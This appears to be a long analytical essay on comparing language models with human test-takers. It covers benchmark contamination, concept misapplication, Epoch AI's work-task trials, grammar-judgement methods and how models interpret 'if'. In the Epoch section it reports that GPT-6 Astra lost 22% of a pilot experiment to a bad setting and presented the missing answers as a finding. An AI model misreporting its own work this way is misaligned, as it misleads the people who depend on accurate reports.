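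Unlike personality questionnaires, exams have right answers, so the GPT-4 experiment can't settle whether exam scores transfer. For knowledge tests, Sühr and colleagues rely on an argument about MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score substantially by training it on legal questions, although nobody would say its general intelligence had increased. If two models have had different amounts of such training, the same MMLU score may not mean the same thing for both, let alone for a model and a person.

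### Questions the model has already seen

Exams also assume that candidates have not seen the paper. Contamination occurs when test questions, often with their answers, are in a model's training text. Past exam papers and AI benchmarks are all over the internet, so a developer can include them without meaning to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can work out 60% of an exam's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It will score

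0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70

On a new paper of the same difficulty it will score only 0.60.

Developers can raise a model's scores without any leak by training it on many questions in the style of a benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a pupil for the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Test designers can guard against leaks by using material that appeared after the model's training text was collected. Mancoridis and colleagues did this for part of their test by taking poems from recent competitions.

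Definitions are an extreme case of familiar material. Many web pages define a haiku, so a model can learn to reproduce the definition without being able to apply it.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't fit it. When asked whether its words rhymed, it correctly said they did not. A person who gave the same explanation would rarely make that mistake and then spot it so easily.

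To measure how common this was, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it tasks that required using the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers doubled that share so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

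| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

When generating examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out a chain of thought, did no better overall than several models without that training.

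The pupil with the 5-8-5 haiku is consistent. To test whether the models were too, the researchers asked each one for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time. This inconsistency may already have been disappearing at the time of the study.

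Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test. A model that answered an MMLU question correctly had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers, including some that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. They counted every unexpected grade as a failure and found an average potemkin rate of 0.62, which they regard as a lower bound because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. However, this method also counts mistakes that many people who understand the concept would make. In one of their examples, Claude knew that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and correctly answered that the two people were third cousins. When grading, it rejected that answer.

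That points to the study's main weakness: it has no human comparison group. Teachers often meet students who can recite a definition but cannot apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that requiring several correct uses along with the definition improved the models' later performance only modestly. They also give examples of errors that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But the rates in the table include every error, human-like or not, so they do not measure how much of the misunderstanding was unlike human misunderstanding. Giving the same questions to a few hundred people who could define the concepts would have answered that.

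Newer models seem to fail in less obvious ways. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as often expert but still well behind people in parts of many tasks, and thinks simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain the gap. If so, a model's weaknesses will be harder to spot in a ten-minute trial than they were in 2024.

### How people generalise from one answer

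Most people never see benchmark results and judge a model from the answers it gives them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these opinions. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and a harder benchmark.

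For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. When their expectations did change, they changed in regular ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could be trained to predict which pairs would change people's expectations, and it did so better than larger, newer models.

An example from the paper shows how these habits can make a better model more harmful. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question. Yet someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with all three subjects. If that person asks the same number of questions in each subject, Model B gets a third of them wrong, while Model A, trusted only with arithmetic, gets none wrong.

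Vafa and colleagues write the performance that users actually get as

Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. A benchmark fixes h in advance, but people choose their questions based on what they believe the model can do. When the researchers combined their data on beliefs with the models' answers, larger models did better if mistakes mattered little. If mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

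These results date from 2024, and most of the participants had little experience with such models. Users may have since learned to expect gaps, and participants who were told nothing about the model had little besides their experience of people to judge it by. Still, when a model is fluent, we have few reasons to drop the habit of judging it like a person.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the office tasks

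Two results from November 2026 show how far that habit can mislead. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a later version of 76,000 lines and computer checks that confirmed the result.

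Three days before Alpöge's release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

The proof passed an outcome check, which establishes that the theorem is true and that Claude, working with a professional mathematician, could prove an extremely hard theorem. Claude did much more than assist. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But a proof needs only one success, however many attempts fail first, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. The result is therefore evidence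 of how good Claude's best work can be, but it gives very little information about how often Claude goes wrong when nothing checks its work.

Epoch's test comes closer to measuring ordinary reliability. Its staff grade each piece of work by hand against a list of requirements, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model met all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached about 82%.

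A model that meets 82% of the requirements can still be far from passing. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each with probability 0.82, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). The 20 requirements and the independence assumption are only for illustration, and real requirements are not independent. Epoch also makes the task list harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The "none on any task" result is therefore partly due to leaving out work the models can already do.

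The mistakes reveal more than the totals. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. In November, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

If someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis applied for a research job at Epoch, the interviewer might worry about their charts, since many good mathematicians draw bad ones. Few interviewers would worry that the applicant might lose a fifth of an experiment to a bad setting and report the loss as a discovery. A person completes a long proof by repeatedly catching their own mistakes, and brings that habit to other work. Lean could catch the mistakes in Claude's proof, but it does not check pilot experiments.

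Alpöge may have used a stronger model than the ones Epoch tested. Comparing two results for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, avoids this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model passed none of Epoch's tasks, though it met 65% of their requirements.

A forecast based on how models are trained would have been better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits formal proofs, which a program can check, much better than judgements about what an experiment has found. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. Training explains the direction of the gap but not how long it will last, and Claude's rise from 65% to about 82% in roughly a month suggests it could close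 quickly.

### Where a human standard fits

Epoch's standard is itself a human one. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a test made for humans to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which displays a number unrelated to any pulse. The analogy fits tests of neuroticism better than tests of algebra, because a model's correct solutions to new algebra problems are still correct, whatever else the model lacks.

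Human exams also have decades of results behind them, so examiners know how hard each question is for people and how scores relate to later performance. Tests made for AI have nothing comparable. Sühr and colleagues admit that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from a handful of originals. New models appear so quickly that a test calibrated on one generation may be out of date before it is ready, whereas people change much more slowly. But this defence of human exams is weakened because a question's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. For example, GPT-5's accuracy at addition depended on whether the number of digits was divisible by three.

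Another advantage of human standards is that the public understands them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 164 for software engineering on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Few people could say what a three-point difference means, while "passed the bar exam" needs no explanation. But people also infer things from a pass that the score does not support, such as that whoever passed will not invent court cases.

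The defence is strongest when a model is meant to do a person's job. An employer then needs to know whether the work is as good as a person's, and can test this without assuming that the model has any human trait. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the test as models improve. The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. The best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8, though the newer tests also gave the models better supporting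 software. A client still has to check each result, because the overall rate does not show which projects the AI will complete to that standard.

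## Grammar tests in which the method of asking decided the result

Language models write nearly faultless English, yet in 2021 and 2023 two teams reported that models did worse than people on grammar tests. Other researchers then asked the questions differently and got much better results, in one case from two of the same models. These models are now old, but the way questions are asked can affect any comparison between a model and people.

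### Three extra words

English verbs agree with their subjects, even when other nouns come in between. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether models could keep track of this when one clause sits inside another:

- The keys that the man **holds** are red.
- The keys that the man near the cabinet **holds** are red.

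Lakretz and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are...", where "keys" goes with "are" and "man" goes with "holds". They gave each model a sentence up to a verb and checked whether it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. In short sentences, without a phrase like "near the cabinets", the models hardly ever got the inner verb wrong. When those three words were added, accuracy on the inner verb fell below 50% if its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the models favoured "hold" more often than "holds".

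A score below 50% suggests that the models were following a misleading rule rather than choosing at random. They might have matched the verb to the majority of the nouns so far, with a lean towards plural verbs, which Lakretz and colleagues found in all their models. Without that lean, the majority rule would also fail on "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", where GPT-2 did not fall below 50%, but with it the rule would fit both results.

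The comparison with people was less reliable. The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, in which people also found the inner verb harder but still beat chance. In 2023 the researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out another mismatch. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no preparation. Millière and Rathkopf use this mismatch as a cautionary tale.

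Lampinen therefore put a few example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the results for two versions of Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Given two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger one did better than people on almost every structure. Both improved considerably with eight examples. Chinchilla is much bigger than GPT-2, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies, but size cannot explain why the same model did better with eight examples than with two.

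Two examples are too few to teach English agreement, and Lampinen notes that they contain less information than the people's instructions did. The models must have already learned most of what they needed, but they may not use it as people do. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that models outperform people on such sentences because they have perfect access to a long stretch of earlier text, while human memory is limited. A model that always has access to the word "man" handles agreement better than people do, which makes it a poor guide to how they read.

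### Comparing probabilities or asking a question

Researchers have two main ways to find out whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. They can compare the probabilities that the model gives to a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. "Every child" is common to both sentences and cancels out, so the ratio of their probabilities is

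[P(has | Every child) / P(have | Every child)] × [P(studied | Every child has) / P(studied | Every child have)]

The model passes if the ratio is above 1. Alternatively, researchers can show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, ask which is better English, and check whether "1" or "2" is the more likely reply.

The example comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). Millière and Rathkopf credit it to a follow-up, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024). The follow-up words the question differently and illustrates it with a sentence about someone who bought "that chair" or "that chairs".

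Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, using 735 minimal pairs. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best score. Asking about the two sentences together worked better than asking about each one separately, at least for models that did better than chance. But in a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 got 80% of the pairs right when asked and only 60% when its probabilities were compared. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may have benefited from the extra Chinese text in the question.

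The results differ because answering a question takes more than knowing grammar. The model has to interpret "better English sentence", apply what it has learned to both candidates and connect the result to a digit. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes another problem, which is that models asked to judge a sentence often start by paraphrasing it and lose the feature under test. For example, a model that restates "Every child have studied" in correct English removes the error it was supposed to find.

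The linguist Roni Katzir objects to excuses of this kind. As Hu and Levy report the argument, a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, but extra time doesn't help a language model, so its mistakes reflect its competence. That argument was reasonable for models that answered at once, but it is much weaker for models that write out a chain of thought, since they do use extra time.

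Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and found that the gap between the methods narrows as models grow. The evidence for grammar is fairly thin, because the effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and two of the five model families stayed near chance on the question at every size tested.

Outside researchers often can't choose the method, because they can compare a model's probabilities only if the developer provides them. OpenAI withdrew access to these probabilities for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

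### The exchange in *PNAS*

The best-known dispute over the two methods ran in the journal *PNAS*. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) wrote 40 grammatical and 40 ungrammatical sentences covering eight features of English. For each sentence, they asked three OpenAI models ten times, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Eighty people judged the same sentences.

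The models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time. They answered yes to 74.7% of the questions and often changed their answer when a question was repeated. People were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent, and their accuracy improved with repetition. A program that always answers yes would score 50%. The figures for davinci3 imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 83% of the ungrammatical ones, so it was not very different from that program.

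Dentella and colleagues anticipated the reply that the models had not understood the task. They argue that if fluent text counts as evidence that a model knows grammar, poor judgements must count as evidence against it. Otherwise, defenders of the claim that models have human-like language abilities could dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, and no result could refute the claim.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They made a minimal pair out of each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two versions. By this method, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every feature except centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), on which people had scored only 47.1%. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of about 0.7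 in magnitude. Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, though 43% of participants accepted such sentences, and it counts singular "themselves" as an error, which many English speakers would dispute.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply in any form. When the researchers gave models the same instruction as people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but davinci2. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by the original answer key. But davinci2 and davinci3, the two original models retested, stayed near chance even with the fairer instruction.

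Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new method held models and people to different standards. People had judged single sentences, while the models now compared pairs, and there were no human results for the pairs. If probability reflects grammaticality, there should be a probability cut-off that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off Leivada and colleagues could find classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the models had scored when asked. They also found generous marking. When one model was supposed to answer C or N and wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted it as a correct C.

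The critics also argue more generally, as the case of Clever Hans showed, that giving the same answers as people does not show that a model has the same ability. A model might give a grammatical sentence the higher probability just because similar sentences are common on the internet, which is not why people judge it grammatical.

### Why no cut-off works

It is unreasonable to expect a probability to provide a cut-off. A bathroom scale can show how much a coat weighs if the same person steps on it with the coat and then without it. But no cut-off on that scale will separate people wearing coats from people without them, because people's own weights vary far more than the weights of coats.

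Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make essentially this argument in mathematical form. The probability of a sentence s depends on the message m that the writer wants to convey and on whether the writer puts it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. The two sentences in a good minimal pair have the same message, so the difference in their probabilities comes mostly from the error. When sentences are unrelated, the difference in message can easily matter more than the error. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

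The theory therefore predicts that a cut-off will work badly. That prediction came after Leivada and colleagues published their result, although Chomsky had said much the same in 1957. In tests of GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, the grammatical sentence had the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. When a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence were picked at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Matching the sentences helps, but the gain is smaller than the gap in *PNAS* between near-perfect scores and 60%.

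The critics are still right that people can judge a sentence with nothing to compare it to, and that a sentence's probability alone doesn't show whether it is grammatical. The coat argument explains why comparing pairs of sentences is the right way to look for grammatical knowledge in a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that a model with that knowledge can judge a single sentence as people can.

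### Tests from 2026

More recent models do much better when asked directly. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment in which Jang and colleagues had people and models rate single sentences for acceptability. Some sentences contained flaws introduced by machine translation, and all had appeared online after the models' training. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's. This test differs from the *PNAS* one, and a clumsy translation may be easier to spot than a misplaced adverb, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to judge sentences one at a time.

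The same experiment supports the critics' point about matching outputs. When a picture came before the sentence, models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly changed. People's ratings do move towards the middle when a text comes first. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, whereas a model processes it as part of the context.

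Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared the methods on 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The test was about which word to stress in an answer. Asked "Who did Phil give a book to?", an English speaker can answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak used 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, such as capitals or italics. Every model did better than chance when Pasternak compared probabilities. Small models did poorly when asked, as in the earlier studies. In some larger models, however, asking which sentence was better gave clearly better results than the other methods, and the largest Gemma 4 model reached 95.3%. Yes-or-no questions about single sentences gave the worst results.

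Pasternak thinks the probability method scored worse because models seldom write words in capitals without a reason, so both sentences were improbable and the comparison was noisy. To test this, he replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Scores fell for both methods, but less when the models could see the two sentences side by side. Hu and Levy's ranking of the methods therefore held for the models of 2023 and for small models since, but a researcher who followed it today could underestimate a large model.

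### Help that is fair and help that gives the answer away

A change to a test is a fair correction if it would not help a system that lacks the ability being tested. Telling a model to answer C or N is clearly fair, because a system that knows no grammar would still have to guess between them. Swapping the order of the two sentences and averaging the results is also fair, because it stops a habit of answering "1" from raising or lowering a model's score.

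Giving a model examples in the prompt is fair when people had practice too, but the examples have to be chosen carefully. If they all have the same structure as the test sentence, a model could pick the right noun by its position without knowing anything about subjects. Eight examples make that easier than two. Feedback during training could teach people the same trick, so both people and models need varied examples.

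*Explain-then-Process* proposes "grammar prompting", in which the model reads an explanation of the relevant grammar before it judges a pair of sentences. This may improve the answers, but whoever writes the explanation has already worked out which rule matters, and that is a large part of what the test was meant to measure. Reusing old test sentences can give the answer away more directly. Dentella and colleagues had put their test sentences and results online, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them before it outperformed people on them.

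Test items can also contain unintended hints. Pasternak checked for these by deleting the context, without which neither sentence in a pair should be better. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the wording did contain slight hints, but the models did far better with the context.

Minimal pairs are harder to classify as fair or unfair. A pair draws attention to the one place where its sentences differ, without revealing which is right, and people also judge more accurately when they can compare. Pairs are therefore a fair way to find out what a model has learned, but comparing the model with people is unfair if the people saw one sentence at a time. Neither side in the *PNAS* debate tested people on pairs, although the experiment would have been inexpensive, with 80 sentences and a median session of about nine minutes.

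## If-sentences that people read differently from logic

Most sentences in the grammar tests had an answer that nearly every English speaker would accept. Sentences with "if" are harder to score, because the logical answer can differ from the one people would give in ordinary conversation. A researcher has to decide which answer counts as correct before scoring anyone.

### What "if" means in logic and in conversation

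Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50." In classical logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The stronger reading, "q if and only if p", is also false when q is true and p is false.

| Paul mowed (p) | Paul got €50 (q) | If p, then q | q if and only if p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | False |
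| No | No | True | True |

In the third row, Paul doesn't mow the lawn but earns €50 some other way, perhaps by cooking dinner. Logic allows this, but most listeners take Mary to mean that Paul will be paid only if he mows. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described this stronger reading in 1971, using a lawn example that *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* retells. According to *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals*, a speaker can cancel it by adding that cleaning the garage will earn the money too. It also doesn't arise when listeners know of other causes, as with "If you drink coffee, your heart rate may go up." Many linguists therefore regard it as an inference about the speaker, not part of the meaning of "if".

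In "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after examples like "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", which *True Clauses and False Connections* (2021) quotes. Some theorists do not count them as real conditionals.

The truth table is a poor guide to everyday "if" in other ways too. For example, it makes "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" true whenever the TV works. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) uses this sentence to show that people expect a real link between its two parts.

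### 313 people and 25 models

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Two of the team, Leivada and Günther, also wrote the critical papers in the *PNAS* exchange on grammar. Each test item gave a short context, an irrelevant detail, an if-sentence and a question. In one item, the lawn has not been mowed, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows it, and the question is whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got €50. In another item, John is not hungry, Mary says that if he is hungry there is pizza in the oven, and the question is whether there is pizza.

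The "if" part is false in both examples, and the researchers called such items "critical". The answer key listed "no" for the lawn and "yes" for the pizza. In control items, the "if" part was true and the context determined the answer. Everyone typed answers in their own words, and the researchers sorted them by hand.

People gave the expected "no" to sentences like the lawn one more than 88% of the time, and the expected "yes" to sentences like the pizza one 57% of the time. An earlier experiment in English had found similar rates, 82% and 58%. The models matched people on the control items but did much worse on the critical ones. Morosi and colleagues divide most of the models into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table. Eight, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, read every "if" as "if and only if". Hardly any model regularly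 answered "yes" to sentences like the pizza one.

A program that gave the same answer to every critical item would score close to some of these results, as the table shows.

| Answer to every critical item | Lawn-type score | Pizza-type score | A model with a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 100% | 0% | Llama 3.3 (97% and 17%) |
| "Can't tell" | 0% | 0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (11% and 3%) |
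| "Yes" | 0% | 100% | Falcon 7B, loosely (6% and 47%) |

### Who decides what is correct

By logic alone, "can't tell" is the right answer to both questions. Mary has not said what happens if Paul doesn't mow, or whether there is pizza if John isn't hungry. GPT-5 scored at or below chance largely because it gave the reading that logic permits. On the pizza sentences, 43% of human answers are also wrong according to the answer key. A model that always gave the expected answer would score 100%, well above people, so it would not be answering as people do.

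The human norm also changes with the conversation. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner showed 98 people videos in which a woman tried three buttons, each playing an animal sound only she could hear. She then said, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants had to say whether the orange button also played a dog barking. "No" meant they had taken her to mean only the blue button, while "can't tell" was the literal reading.

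When someone had asked the woman which of the buttons would play a dog, 65% of the answers were "no". When someone had asked her what the blue button would do, only 22% were. Her sentence was the same in both conversations, but a model that always said "can't tell" would agree with 35% of human answers in the first and 78% in the second. (These figures leave out a few "yes" answers.) In another experiment, people were less likely to answer "no" if she had tried only two of the three buttons. In the lawn item, nobody asks Mary anything, so readers have to imagine what she was replying to.

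Morosi and colleagues attribute the models' results to a "decontextualization bias", a preference for literal meaning that comes from never having used language in real situations. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that this fully explains the results. They studied "some", which people usually take to mean "not all", and "or", which people often take to mean "not both". They varied only how long each model reasoned before answering, keeping its weights fixed. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models read at least one of these words more literally, and so did GPT-5.

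To see when the change happened, Kou and colleagues cut off the chain of thought at different points and made the model answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose the everyday "not all" reading 36% of the time with no chain of thought, 52% after the first 128 tokens and 1% at the end, so it could produce that reading but moved away from it with further reasoning. Meanwhile, its accuracy rose by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, which are replies such as "I wore gloves" to someone asking about fingerprints. Such replies depend on context far more than "some" does.

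Training also affects how literally a model reads words. The base version of OLMo 3, an open model, read "some" as "not all" in 76% of cases. After training on written-out reasoning, the model was more literal and did so in 40%. The base model had no more experience of the world than the later version, so lack of experience cannot explain the drop. However, similar training made one Qwen model less literal, and DeepSeek-V4 became less literal when it reasoned. Kou and colleagues did not test "if", and Morosi and colleagues found no overall difference between reasoning models and others.

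### Exclusions and missing categories

Morosi and colleagues recruited 364 people and excluded 51 for failing more than three of the nine filler questions that checked attention, reporting a language disorder, or being neurodivergent. They did not screen the models this way. They kept DistilBERT, a small model built to pick answers out of a passage, which scored zero, and Falcon 7B, which tended to answer yes to everything. Including such models lowers the models' average and exaggerates the differences between them. It does not explain the main result, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which nobody would exclude as too weak, also scored low.

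The sorting of answers is more of a problem, because the researchers put human answers into three categories (true, false and undetermined) but describe only true and false for models. Taken literally, that would mean Gemini 2.5 Pro usually said both that Paul got the money and that there was no pizza, which no reading of "if" produces. More likely, it said that it couldn't tell and the researchers marked this wrong in both cases, as they did for people. If so, the scores are comparable and only the description is incomplete.

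The division between the two groups of models is less certain. A careful reader asked whether something is true "based on what Mary says" might answer "no" and mean only that her words don't establish it. Someone who takes "if" to mean "if and only if" would give the same answer. Some of the eight models in that group may therefore have been cautious, and so may some of the people who said "no" about the lawn. The full wording of the answers could help distinguish caution from the "if and only if" reading. However the models are grouped, few said that the pizza was there.

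### Mistakes that models share with people

In other tests, models have departed from logic in the same direction as people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) examines content effects, in which the subject matter of an argument affects how well people judge its logic. For example, many people accept this argument: all students read, some people who read also write essays, therefore some students write essays. It is invalid because the essay writers might all be non-students. Far fewer people accept the argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", though the logic is the same.

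The models tested, including Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, showed the same bias. Most also showed it on the card-selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Models also did better on realistic rules, but they were generally more accurate than people and made different mistakes. They chose the pair D and 3 less often and cards like F more often.

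Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because models copy the faulty inferences in human text, or because they learn that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps them predict text. Either way, we would expect the bias from the statistics of the training text.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the bias in newer models and measured it. With A for accuracy, their content effect is

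CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

where "plausible" refers to the conclusion. A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means that it decides everything. Answering at once, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one, such as "Some dogs are cats". It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 67.5% of those with plausible ones. Its content effect was therefore about 0.35. When it wrote out its reasoning first, this fell to about 0.10, and for the newer Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

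The effect persists on the card task even when a model reasons before answering. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) compared arbitrary rules about letters and numbers with rules about what people must do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled. All nine open models did better on the "must" rules. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, got 98.8% of those right and 60% of the arbitrary ones. Fewer than 10% of people solve the arbitrary version, so the model shared the human weakness, but much more mildly. The "must" rules were also more familiar, so the experiment cannot show whether the word "must" made the difference.

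These tasks ask what follows or which cards would expose a broken rule, so logic is the stated norm and a human-like answer can be a mistake. Mary's listeners are given no such instruction. If researchers choose the norm after seeing the answers, they can fault a model for answering too logically in the pizza example and too much like a human in the dogs and cats example.

### Three aims for a test

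One possible aim is to give answers that are correct by a norm fixed in advance, regardless of how many people would give the same answers. This aim suits a logic tutor or a program that checks proofs. Morosi and colleagues also score answers against a fixed norm, but they take theirs from theories of conversation.

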